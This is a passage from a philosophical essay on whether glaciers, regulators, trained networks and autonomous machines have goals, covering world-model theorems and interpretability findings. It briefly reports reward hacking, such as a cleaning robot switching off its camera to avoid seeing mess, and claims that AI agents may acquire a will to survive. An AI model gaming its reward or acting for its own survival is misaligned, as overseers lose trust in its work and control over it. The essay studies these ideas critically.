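Natural selection gives the glacier no goal, because glaciers do not reproduce. Icebergs break off some of them, but an iceberg doesn't grow into a new glacier with the features of the old one. Warm centuries melt the glaciers that start on low ground and spare many that start higher up, but the survivors start high because of the mountains they lie on, not because they inherited this from earlier glaciers. Even Bedau's clay, which copies its own flaws, is closer to being a product of selection.

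The best argument that a glacier has a goal is that it helps to maintain itself. Thick ice has a high surface, where the air is colder, so its thickness helps to preserve it.

Imagine a plain 500 metres below the equilibrium line. All the snow that falls on it melts each summer, so ice never builds up. Now suppose that an ice cap 100 kilometres wide already covers the plain, left over from a colder age. In a simple model that Oerlemans describes, ice gives way once the stress at its base reaches a certain limit, so the height of the cap above the plain is

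h = √(σx)

where x is the distance from the nearer edge and σ, which depends on the strength of the ice, is between about 10 and 40 metres. If σ is 20 metres, the middle of the cap is 1,000 metres high and the average height is two thirds of that, or about 670 metres. The average surface is therefore well above the equilibrium line, and the cap gains more ice than it loses. The weight of so much ice also pushes down the rock beneath it, which could lower the surface by about 15 per cent, but even then the average height would be about 565 metres.

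The ice cap survives because it is already there. If someone removed it, a new cap could not form on the plain until the climate had cooled by roughly five degrees. In this respect the ice cap resembles a cell, which also depends on structures it made itself.

However, nothing in the ice cap slows its decline, whereas *E. coli* can switch to another sugar when glucose runs out. An ice cap about 56 kilometres wide would have an average height of exactly 500 metres, so its gains and losses would cancel. If it were slightly wider, it would gain ice, spread and become higher still. If it were slightly narrower, it would lose ice, sink into warmer air and then lose ice even faster. This positive feedback drives the cap away from the balanced size in either direction.

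The valley glacier and the ice cap therefore each have one of the features that a cell combines. On a slope, a glacier that grows too long reaches lower and warmer ground, which shortens it again. But it is the slope of the valley that makes this happen, and the glacier did not make the valley. On a flat plain, the ice does make the high ground that it needs, but nothing returns it to a particular size. (Real ice masses can have some of both features. A valley glacier also gets colder at the surface as it thickens, and mountains may surround an ice cap.)

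The ice cap is also much simpler inside than a cell, with no distinct parts that produce one another. Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as nested in relations of means and ends that connect them to the maintenance of the whole, and such relations are hard to find in an ice cap. Its most noticeable activity is flowing, which carries ice from the cold middle to the warm edge, where it melts. The ice flows in the same way even when the cap is bound to disappear, which counts against calling the flow a means of survival, although spreading does give the cap a wider base on which it can grow taller.

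Whether the ice cap maintains itself depends on what counts as self-maintenance. In the broadest sense it does, because it helps to produce the conditions of its own existence. But its parts do not maintain one another and it does not regulate itself, so it does not meet the requirements of Bich and most others in this tradition. It seems right to require more than the broadest sense does, because otherwise a large enough heap of snow would have the goal of staying frozen.

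### Whether it helps to say that the glacier wants something

Minsky's *Intentions* describes a ball that seems to try to get around obstacles as it rolls down a slope. People who know about gravity say that the ball is not trying, and that the impression of trying exists only in the watcher's mind. But Minsky points out that the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert found a way to predict the ball's behavior perfectly by describing it as a system whose goal is to reduce its own energy. Minsky thinks it is futile to ask whether such systems "really" want anything, and that we should use the word "goal" where it makes things easier to describe.

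The ice can be described as having the goal of reducing its energy, but the glacier as a whole can't. A piece of ice loses potential energy as it moves downhill. A glacier of steady length has about the same energy from year to year, because new snow at the top replaces what the moving ice has lost. The goal of reducing its energy would therefore not predict its length.

An observer who supposes that the glacier wants to be 10 kilometres long will correctly predict that it will grow back after losing its tongue, but will be wrong as soon as the climate changes. Supposing that the glacier wants its average surface to be level with the equilibrium line gives the right length in both climates. But the observer has to do the same calculation as before to find that length, and then needs the thickness of the ice and the rate of melting to work out how long the change will take. Assuming a goal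 therefore saves no work here, whereas in Dennett's chess example, someone who assumed that the computer wanted to win could skip an enormous calculation.

*The beginnings of purpose* says that talking about where a storm "wants" to go can be a useful shorthand. The same is true of a glacier, and a mountaineer might say that it "wants" to go through a certain gap. But the mountaineer knows this from the slope of the ice, and would learn nothing more about the glacier by asking what else it wants.

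Some people have thought of glaciers as agents in a much fuller sense. In *Do Glaciers Listen?* (2005), the anthropologist Julie Cruikshank recorded oral traditions of Tlingit and Athapaskan people who live near the large glaciers where Alaska, British Columbia and the Yukon meet. In these traditions, glaciers listen to people and respond to their behavior. Boastful or careless talk can offend a glacier, and so can the smell of grease cooking nearby.

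Besides describing glaciers, these traditions teach people how to behave toward one another and toward a dangerous landscape, so it would be a mistake to judge them only as glaciology. Some glaciers in the region also behave in ways that the formula for steady length cannot predict. They move slowly for decades and then surge forward by several kilometres in a year or two, even when the weather has hardly changed. Glaciologists explain these surges mainly by changes in the water and friction beneath the ice. If surges followed insults more often than expected by chance, that would be a good reason to think that glaciers represent what people say, but there doesn't seem to be any evidence that they do.

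### Whether anything in the glacier stands for its length

Minsky thinks it is futile to ask what a ball really wants, but he describes what we usually look for before we agree that something has a goal. His example is Builder, a program that stacks blocks and rebuilds its tower whenever someone knocks it down. He says that Builder would need both this persistence and something like an image or a description of a tower inside it.

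A glacier contains no description of its steady length. The heated room with the faulty thermometer was still set to 20 degrees and was missing its target. If dark dust settles on a glacier, the ice absorbs more sunlight and melts faster, and the glacier shrinks to a new steady length, perhaps 9 kilometres instead of 10. But nothing in it is still set to 10 kilometres, so there is no reason to say that it is missing a target.

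A glacier contains traces of the past. Its layers of ice hold dust and air from earlier centuries, and researchers can use its changing length to work out how the climate has changed. Its present length also affects what it will do next. But these traces don't describe a state that the glacier has yet to reach, just as a footprint doesn't describe where the walker was going.

Requiring either natural selection or self-maintenance would distinguish the squirrel from the glacier, even if the squirrel has never imagined winter. Requiring representation would also exclude the glacier, but it might exclude *E. coli* and the Watt governor too. So one can deny that glaciers have goals without claiming that goals must be imagined.

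| Criterion | Does the glacier meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence and plasticity | Yes, to a limited degree | It returns to a steady length from different starts, but that length changes with the climate |
| Choice of means | No | The ice follows the slope of its own surface and cannot take a detour |
| Independent regulation | No, if this requires a separate signal | Lower ground melts the extra ice directly |
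| Natural selection | No | Glaciers do not reproduce or pass on their features |
| Self-maintenance | Only in the broadest sense | An ice cap keeps its own surface cold, but has no parts that regulate or produce one another |
| Observer's best description | Probably not | Describing it as having a goal saves no work in predicting it |
| Represented goal | No | Nothing in it stands for a length it has not reached |

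## Whether reliable goal-seeking requires a model of the future

A squirrel may bury nuts every autumn by instinct alone, but a cook who can make whatever dish a guest asks for seems to need some idea of what heat does to an egg. So even if having a goal does not require imagination, reliably reaching many different goals might require a world model, an internal structure that can be used to predict the effects of possible actions. Mathematicians can partly settle this question by proof, because it concerns what success requires rather than what the word "goal" means.

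### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt at a proof is Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They concluded that regulating a system well requires modeling it, and that the brain must therefore model its surroundings.

In their setup, something outside the regulator, such as the weather, is in one of several states, S. The regulator responds with a state of its own, R, such as a heater setting. Together these determine the outcome, Z, such as the temperature of a room. A regulator is successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, which Conant and Ashby measure by its entropy:

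H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as the outcomes spread over more possibilities.

Suppose that on cold days the heater sometimes goes to high and sometimes to low, and that the two settings produce different temperatures. If on cold days it always chose the setting that produces the temperature that is more common overall, or either setting if the two are equally common, the outcomes would be less spread out and their entropy would fall. So a regulator that minimizes entropy never mixes settings that lead to different outcomes in the same weather. It might still choose randomly between two settings that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. Without that randomness, each state of the weather leads to exactly one setting, so R = h(S) for some function h.

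*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that tosses a coin in one of those states gets the same outcome five times out of six, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. Without the coin toss, it gets that outcome every time, and the entropy is zero.

The theorem therefore proves that the simplest of the best regulators responds to each state in one fixed way. This is much weaker than the paper's title, because the response can be the same in every state. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees Celsius whatever the weather as long as its heater is off, a broken heater would be a perfect regulator of the cellar and, by Conant and Ashby's definition, a model of the weather. Low entropy is also a strange standard of success, since a thermostat that reliably held a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit would meet it. Thobani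 (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition covers systems that use no internal model. He thinks that a real model must make predictions that represent things in the system, and that the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour.

The theorem does not refer to the future either, although Conant and Ashby were interested in anticipation. If a cow's blood cools, its muscles and liver produce more heat. But when icy air blows past the cow, its skin detects the cold and its blood gets warmer without cooling first. Conant and Ashby considered this a better kind of regulation, because a system that responds only to errors cannot prevent every error, as with the heated room that settled at 18 degrees. A fixed connection that makes the muscles produce heat when the skin is cold would be enough for the cow to act in advance,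 so it need not predict anything.

John Wentworth repairs the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) by adding conditions under which a regulator must store information about the world. Suppose a sailor studies weather charts in the morning but learns her destination only at noon. She can't look at the charts again, so she takes notes, keeping them as short as possible. If every difference in the weather would matter for at least one possible destination, her notes must contain everything she learned about the weather and nothing else. In Wentworth's version, the best notes are equivalent to a list of the probabilities of each state of the world, given what the regulator has observed, though they may be in any code.

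So a regulator needs a model if it makes the best possible decisions, has to remember earlier information, uses resources to store it, and does not know in advance which problem it will face. The last condition comes closest to what distinguishes the cook. A thermostat never meets this condition because it faces the same problem every day.

### Watt's governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the steam-engine governor as an example of control without internal representations. An engineer who approached the problem as one of calculation might build a device that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, works out how far to move the valve, and then moves it. Watt's governor has no such sequence of steps. The angle θ of its arms changes according to

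d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

where ω is the speed of the engine, n depends on the gearing, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is the friction at the hinges. The first term moves the arms outward, the second pulls them down, and the third slows them. Meanwhile the angle controls the valve, which affects ω. Everything in the equation concerns the present moment, and no part of the governor works out how fast the engine will be turning a second later.

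The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms does represent the speed of the engine's flywheel. This may be right, since the angle varies with the speed and the valve depends on the angle. But the arms would then represent the engine's current speed, which the governor could do without a model of the future.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that many artificial creatures perform tasks without any apparent model. They prove that an observer can nevertheless interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates in response to what it senses. Their theorem covers both a thermostat that regulates a room and an organism that regulates its own temperature. However, the observer chooses what counts as success and how to interpret the regulator's states, and the beliefs may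 be trivial. An observer might credit a very simple regulator only with the belief that anything could be happening outside. Their account is close to Dennett's view of goals, and it gives no reason to think that the governor predicts anything.

The governor shows that a system can pursue one goal well without a model of the future. But it can't take on a new goal unless someone changes its weights or linkage, so it isn't evidence about whether a system that can reach any goal it receives needs such a model.

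### What an agent's choices reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at achieving a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain the information needed to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions.

The environment in the proof has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. In each state, an action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, P. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. Suppose, for example, that a robot vacuum works in a flat with a sticky door. Each push opens the door 30 per cent of the time, and the door swings shut after the robot goes through, so the robot can go back and try again.

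Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on their error. This specific definition helps because researchers apply the term to many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions models that generate video, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. More complicated goals join these in sequence. A robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to its charger. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a broken machine or finding an engineer and telling her about it.

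For every goal of up to n stages, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is the permitted failure rate. So if the best possible agent would succeed 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.5, this agent must succeed at least 30 per cent of the time.

We can find out what the vacuum's behaviour implies about the door by giving it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can turn left and then get through the door on at most r of its next ten pushes, or turn right and then get through on more than r. It can't influence the door, so its best strategy is to choose the more likely alternative, and its first turn shows which one it chose.

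If r is 2, the chance of getting through at most twice is about 38 per cent, so a perfect agent turns right. If r is 3, the chance of getting through at most three times is about 65 per cent, so it turns left. The agent switches at three successes out of ten, which gives an estimate of 0.3 for the chance that the door opens. The estimate is rough, because the agent would switch at the same point for any door that opens between about 26 and 35 per cent of the time. More pushes would narrow the range.

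The estimate is less exact for a worse agent. If δ is 0.5, the vacuum may turn either way when r is 2 or 3, because the less likely alternative is still more than half as likely as the other. But it must turn right when r is 1 and left when r is 4, since the odds are then about 85 to 15. So the switch comes at 2, 3 or 4, which puts the estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, the error is at most

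√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the sticky door, with δ at 0.5, the error is at most 0.09 if the agent can handle goals of 101 stages, and at most 0.03 if it can handle goals of 1,001. Even an agent that succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals of 1,001 stages would reveal the door's probability to within 0.065.

Rare events are an exception. Suppose one push in a thousand breaks the door. For a perfect agent with goals of 101 stages, the limit on the error is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability of a break, so the agent might have learned nothing about the danger.

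The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. If the vacuum only ever has to get through the door on its next move, it needs to know that pushing is more likely to work than waiting, but its choice is the same whether pushing works 30 per cent of the time or 90. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could infer useful limits on the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chose perfectly. An agent's choices reveal more when its goals have many stages, because the best choice over repeated attempts can depend on how likely each attempt is to work.

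They also tried their method on a trained agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely on some goals at every number of stages they tested, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agent learned to handle longer goals. This makes the result less likely to depend on unrealistic competence, although the environment was tiny.

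### A model that nobody consults

The theorem is about an agent's behavior and applies whatever is inside the agent. Richens and colleagues state that they have not shown that the agent uses its world model to plan.

A huge printed table could list the right action for every goal and every history. A clerk who looked up each move in it would pass as a general agent, and we could work out the door's probability from the entries. But neither the clerk nor the table would be predicting what the door will do. Under the theorem, world models are unavoidable in the sense that whoever compiled the table must have known or discovered a good deal about the door.

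*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and agents that can't see everything around them. The random agents must have a failure rate below one half, because otherwise they could always toss a coin between the alternatives, and we could learn nothing from their choices.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Suppose the vacuum must choose between getting through the door on its next push and failing on its next three. The chances are 30 and 34 per cent, so it should choose the failures. If the second goal is changed to four failures, its chance drops to 24 per cent, and the vacuum should choose to get through. From these two choices alone, we can infer that each push has between about a 28 and 32 per cent chance of getting the vacuum through the door.

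His proof for agents with limited sight shows that these goals demand little intelligence. After its first choice, the agent can wander at random, because it has no time limit and will eventually come back to the door. It needs skill only to decide which alternative is likelier. Cifuentes notes that this result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. It can also fail if goals concern what the agent observes rather than the true state of the world. Without knowing anything about its surroundings, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could reach every such goal that any agent can reach.

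This suggests that the theorem is less surprising than it first seems. Getting through a door at most three times in ten is more like a bet than an ordinary goal, and an agent that succeeds at such goals for every door must in some sense have the odds right. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would probably also be enough, but the proof does not show that everyday goals are among them. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that agents competent at everything are generally unattainable, and proves a more local result: success on a small set of checkable goals guarantees that an agent has certain transitions right. A squirrel might then have an accurate model of how nuts behave in soft earth without having a model of winter.

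To show that a system uses a model to imagine, researchers have to find something inside it that stands for a future state or action, change it, and see whether the system's behaviour changes to match. Several groups have done this with trained networks.

### Box-pushing puzzles

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play by trial and error, without giving it a simulator or a search procedure. It solved more puzzles when they gave it extra time to compute before its first move, which suggests it did more than react to the position.

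*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a search for plans inside such a network. The researchers trained probes, simple formulas that read a particular fact from the network's internal activity, such as the direction in which it will push a box. They then altered the activity to correspond to a different direction and checked whether the network's next action changed to match. Altering the direction of the boxes had a strong effect, altering the player's own direction had a mild effect, and altering most of the other facts had little effect. So a fact that researchers can read from a network may have little influence on what the network does, much as we could work out the door's probability from a table that never predicts anything.

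*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) locates the plan more exactly, in groups of units that represent moving a box or the player in a given direction. Some of them represent plans for different boxes to cross the same squares at different times. The researchers removed information from the rest of the network, and the results suggested that most of the long-term planning on difficult puzzles happens within these groups. They also changed the units' activity across 10,000 moves and could usually make the network act differently, though less reliably with the units for the player's movement.

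In a similar network, Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) found that plans grow forward from the boxes and backward from the target squares, and that the network can drop a path that turns out to be blocked. This is good evidence of simulation, if simulating part of the future is enough. The network seems to represent possible routes and choose one before it moves, although its designers did not program it to plan. But these are small networks trained on a single game with fixed rules, and their plans are mainly paths across a board.

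### A rhyme chosen in advance

A language model produces text one piece at a time, so it could write a line of verse and choose the rhyme only at the end. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by the company, does this. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit".

The researchers built a copy of the model's computations from features that each respond to a recognisable idea, and traced how these features influenced one another. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", even though this did not rhyme. In a test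 on 25 poems, adding a word's feature this way made the line end with that word about 70 per cent of the time.

The model therefore represented a word before writing it, and that representation influenced the words leading up to it. It also had at least two candidate words available at once. However, a rhyme is a short-range goal, and the model had to anticipate only its own next line, so the result does not show that it can predict how anything outside it will respond. The copy also reproduces only part of what the model does, and the researchers said the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

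### Playing well without search

Chess programs traditionally search through possible moves and replies before choosing a move. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to judge positions directly, using ten million games that the search program Stockfish had evaluated. The network didn't search when it played, but it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games.

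The network plays without looking ahead, but it learned from evaluations that Stockfish produced by looking ahead billions of times. Like the clerk's table, it depends on predictions made beforehand. Search also still improves play. In 2017 the Go program AlphaGo Zero had a rating of about 5,200 when it searched, and about 3,100 when it played its network's top-ranked move without searching.

A network can look ahead to some extent without a search procedure, even if it appears only to react, and its moves alone won't show whether it does. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network from the chess program Leela without its usual search. They replaced its activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. This often disturbed its choice of the current move far more when the square was where its best move two turns later would land. They could also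 predict that later move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy. They had selected puzzles with one clearly best line of play, so the network may look ahead less in ordinary positions.

### Practising in imagined worlds

The Dreamer programs, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, have an explicit world model. A Dreamer agent learns from experience to compress what it sees into an internal state and to predict the next state and reward for each action. It then practises on futures the model generates. In the third version, published in *Nature* in 2025, the model predicts about 15 steps ahead from moments the agent has experienced, and the agent learns which actions lead to good results in these predictions.

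That version learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and it was the first program to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human examples. To find out whether the model mattered, the researchers blocked different signals from shaping what it learned. Performance depended mostly on the signal from predicting what the agent would see, and much less on the reward signal. A fourth version, from later in 2025, learned Minecraft from recordings of people playing and practised only inside its own model. It found diamonds in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, but did better than a version that only imitated the recordings.

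A learned model can also mislead an agent. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent in a learned imitation of a shooting game, where it discovered a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing, but this did not work in the real game.

Some researchers now build such models for agents that work with text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem of Richens and colleagues as proof that general agents need world models, but it also describes training a language model specifically to simulate the environments agents act in. The simulator can be separate from the agent or part of the same system. There would be less reason to build one if every capable agent already had a world model it could easily use.

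Dreamer is the clearest case of a machine that compares imagined futures, but it does this only while it is learning. When it plays, it uses the world model to keep track of its situation and then chooses an action without predicting what might happen next. Someone who holds that goals must be imagined therefore has to decide whether past imagining counts. If it does not, a Dreamer agent walking toward a diamond has no goal, although it learned to walk there by imagining the results. If it does, a system can still have a goal after it stops imagining, and it is hard to see why a squirrel should need to imagine winter when the real winters her ancestors lived through shaped her behavior, as imagined futures shaped Dreamer's.

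## Whether an autonomous machine has goals of its own

A Dreamer agent looking for diamonds in Minecraft seems to have a goal by many of the standards that apply to a squirrel looking for a buried nut. It can start from many places and get round obstacles, and imagined futures shaped how it acts. But researchers chose to reward it for finding diamonds. If they had rewarded it for collecting dirt, it would have learned to do that instead, so one can ask whether the goal is the agent's or theirs.

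Public arguments about AI often depend on whether a machine can have goals of its own. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that the machines' desires, not their intelligence, frighten people in such stories, and asks whether a machine can want anything at all. People who think a machine cannot want anything usually give one of three reasons: somebody else supplied its goals, it has nothing to lose, or it cannot change its goals.

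### Goals that somebody else supplied

Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that an algorithm always acts on someone's behalf, because a person provided its instructions, data and measure of success. He thinks this is true even of a language model trained on a huge amount of text, since its makers still set the task of continuing text. Organisms, in his view, set their own goals, starting with staying alive.

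Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle to reach a similar view. A wooden bed burns or rots because of what wood is, but nothing in wood makes it tend toward giving people somewhere to sleep. The carpenter imposes that end. Fourie thinks AI systems are like the bed in this respect, but adds that people may impose different and possibly conflicting ends on the hardware, the trained model and the service built on it. It may therefore be hard to say whose goal a machine is pursuing, even if the goal is never the machine's own.

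Organisms did not supply their own first goals either. Natural selection gave squirrels their tendency to bury nuts, and parents give children many of their ambitions. A woman whose parents pushed her to learn the violin may come to love it, and by the time she is forty nobody would say that her wish to play well is still theirs. So a goal can be one's own even if it came from outside. The remaining difference is that engineers intended the robot vacuum to return to its dock, while natural selection has no foresight or intentions.

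A designer's foresight does not seem to affect whether a goal is a machine's own. Suppose a breeder produces dogs that love to herd sheep, while the same tendency spreads by chance among strays. Both groups have the same nerves, behave in the same way and get equally upset when someone keeps them from the sheep. It would be odd to say that only the strays have a goal of their own. Lacking a designer does not make a goal a thing's own either. If a thermostat came together by chance, nobody would be more inclined to say that its goal was its own.

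The manufacturer's ability to change the vacuum's goal with an update doesn't show that its current goal isn't its own. A drug or a head injury can change what a person wants, but her earlier wants were still hers.

Foresight also explains less about machines that learn. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AI developers play the role of natural selection, not of an engineer who designs a machine from first principles. They push a system toward the behaviour they want without knowing which inner structures will produce it. This exaggerates a little, since developers choose the training data for a purpose, test the result and try again, which is more like breeding dogs. But breeders also get traits they never wanted. If a goal belongs to the designer only because the designer foresaw it, then a goal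 that arose by accident in training does not belong to the designer, and it is unclear who could own it except the machine.

### Nothing to lose

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, give a different reason. They think motivation ultimately comes from being fragile and mortal, and that the right thing for any organism to do is fundamentally whatever keeps it alive. Jaeger draws on the philosopher Daniel Nicholson, who argues that an organism's activity serves the organism, while a machine's serves its maker or user.

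This argument rests on closure (a cell makes its own parts) and precariousness (it falls apart if it stops making them). Jaeger contrasts the cell with a computer. A cell's genes carry instructions for the enzymes that read the genes, so the cell builds the equipment that runs its own "software". A computer program does not build its processor, can move to another computer, and usually does nothing to keep the first one in repair.

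Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, looks to physics for the difference between living things and machines. A digital computer needs each of its switches to be clearly on or off, so engineers design it to suppress random fluctuations. Kiefer argues that living things use such fluctuations to generate their own movement. He compares life to a fire, which somebody may have to light but which then draws in air and spreads by itself. A simulated agent has no such source of activity, which he thinks predicts "reward hacking", where a system gets its reward without doing what the designer wanted. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera.

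Reward hacking is weak evidence that machines lack real motives, because people do similar things. Someone who takes heroin feels rewarded without achieving any of the things that usually bring that feeling, but we do not conclude that people lack real motives. Kiefer's more basic claim, that desire requires a body in which thinking and physical change are inseparable, might still be right. But it needs an argument that random fluctuations contribute something to desire that a digital system could not provide by other means.

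Some machines maintain their own energy supply. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled "tortoises" that could return to a lighted hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. In the 2000s researchers in Bristol built robots that ran on electricity from bacteria, which the researchers fed dead flies. These machines can run out of fuel, but having something to lose takes more than that. A tortoise with a flat battery is undamaged and will work again if someone charges it next year, whereas feeding a squirrel that has starved to death will not revive her.

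Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, adopts a definition on which an agent must capture energy, use it to maintain itself and be able to reproduce. Bacteria meet this definition, but viruses do not, because they are inert outside a cell. Hossaini thinks engineers could deliberately or accidentally build machines that meet it, and that these could spread like zebra mussels without being intelligent. He wants engineering standards that stop machines from harvesting energy directly from their surroundings, and audits of energy use on the internet to look for agents that have already emerged.

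If machines with something to lose are possible, then having nothing to lose is only a feature of present machines. Jaeger would probably reply that these would no longer be machines in his sense, since he expects any artificial general intelligence to come out of a biological laboratory. But then the claim that machines cannot have goals of their own depends partly on how he defines "machine".

Some people also have goals that go against their survival. Jaeger grants exceptions to the rule that organisms try to stay alive. He explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to offspring and relatives, and says that suicide takes considerable effort against an innate instinct. But a woman might go on hunger strike to change a law that affects nobody in her family. Changing the law is as much her own goal as eating is, and she may care about it more.

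A better version of the argument is that although particular goals need not serve survival, only something whose life is at risk can care about anything. But if a medicine made the woman permanently safe from hunger, injury and old age, she would presumably still want the law to change, and would be disappointed if it did not. She did learn to care about things while she was mortal, but that leaves open whether something else could come to care in another way. Kiefer himself doubts that agency is essentially a drive to preserve oneself no matter what, at least if the "self" is defined narrowly.

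This makes it doubtful that being hard to kill would prevent a machine from caring about anything, but it gives us no reason to think that any present machine does.

### Changing one's ends

A person can change goals, for example by tiring of the violin and deciding to become a nurse. Jaeger claims that a language model cannot set its own goals and never will, because its makers fixed its task in advance. Yet autotelic agents already invent targets for themselves, and newer systems can change their plans a good deal while they work. It is unclear whether any of this amounts to changing their ends.

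Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, claims that AI agents can now represent, evaluate and revise their own goals. Such an agent typically plans, acts, observes and evaluates the result, and then refines the plan. An agent asked to find a cheap way to reach New York might therefore give up on flights and look for trains. But it would do this in order to make the trip, as Joan did when she changed her mind about flying. Haidemariam also claims that these systems can sustain a purpose through their own self-evaluation, and suggests measuring how well a system recovers its purpose after a disturbance. A high score would be good evidence of persistence, but a system could get one without ever questioning its original purpose.

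*Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own* (Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that initially does not represent itself as having goals. It monitors its own actions, such as moving a block from one place to another, and learns what each action requires and changes, and which things must happen before others. From this it infers that its behaviour can be understood as an attempt to reach a certain arrangement, and it explains each move by what it contributed.

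So far the program is like a woman who notices that she has gone to the same café every day for a month and concludes that she must like the waiter. She could be right, or she could have misread a habit. Botelho and colleagues distinguish a system that only sees itself as having goals from one that "adopts" them, meaning that it then shapes its behaviour to achieve them. Adopting a goal is closer to setting one, although the goal still describes what the system was already doing.

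Botelho and colleagues also answer the claim that only living things can have motives of their own. They say that a bacterium, like a program, does only what its present state and the forces acting on it determine. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that following rules is incompatible with having goals. But a bacterium and a program could both follow rules and still differ in whether they have a stake in the result, so the reply does not answer someone who thinks that only the bacterium has one.

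People's ability to change their goals has limits, because they have to judge each new goal by some preference they already have. Squirrels presumably do not reconsider whether to bury nuts at all. If having a goal of one's own requires being able to give it up on reflection, squirrels have none. The ability to revise goals may be an important difference between people and robot vacuums, but it also distinguishes people from most other organisms.

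### Two networks with the same score

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures, or "animats", that differ inside but do equally well. Each animat lived on a grid of 16 by 36 squares, where blocks fell one at a time while drifting left or right. It had to catch blocks one square wide and avoid blocks three squares wide. Its brain had up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, each either on or off. Fifty separate populations began with no connections between these parts and evolved for 60,000 generations through random mutation and selection for correct catches and avoidances. By the end, 13 of the fifty had produced animats with perfect scores.

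Albantakis compares two of the perfect creatures. In one brain, signals ran only forward, from the sensors toward the motors. In the other, two hidden elements also sent signals back to each other. Six of the 13 successful populations evolved loops of this kind. An observer could describe both creatures as trying to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, and would predict their behavior perfectly.

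To compare their organisation, Albantakis uses integrated information theory, which its supporters mainly use to explain consciousness. Its measure, Φ, is roughly the smallest amount of information about a system's own causes and effects that would be lost by dividing it in two. Φ is zero for the brain in which signals only run forward, because at least one part is unaffected by the rest, and above zero for the two elements that influence each other. Albantakis concludes that those two elements form a single thing with its own boundary, whereas the other brain is a series of switches that an observer groups together. She thinks that whether a goal means anything to a system depends on what the system is rather than what it does.

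Albantakis thinks that finding information about blocks inside the animats' brains would not settle the question either, because the researcher decides in advance which features to look for, such as the size of a block. We could therefore learn what the brain's activity means to the researcher without learning what, if anything, it means to the animat.

In the experiment, animats with differently organised brains performed equally well, so we cannot infer from a perfect score which kind of brain produced it. The step from integration to owning a goal depends on a disputed theory. Integration also requires very little, since even two switches in a loop have it. Albantakis regards it as necessary but not sufficient for intrinsic goals, and says the animats are still a long way from having them.

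Albantakis adds that a network without loops could in principle solve any task if it had enough elements and time, so very complicated behaviour would not prove integration. It might still be a clue, because evolution tended to produce more integrated brains when the task was harder and the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 but avoid sizes 4 and 5. But supporters of the theory think that an ordinary digital computer would have very little integration even if it simulated a human brain perfectly, because integration depends on the wiring, not the program. Anyone who thinks that goals depend on how a system works, whatever it is made of, will find this hard to accept.

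### Levin's continuum

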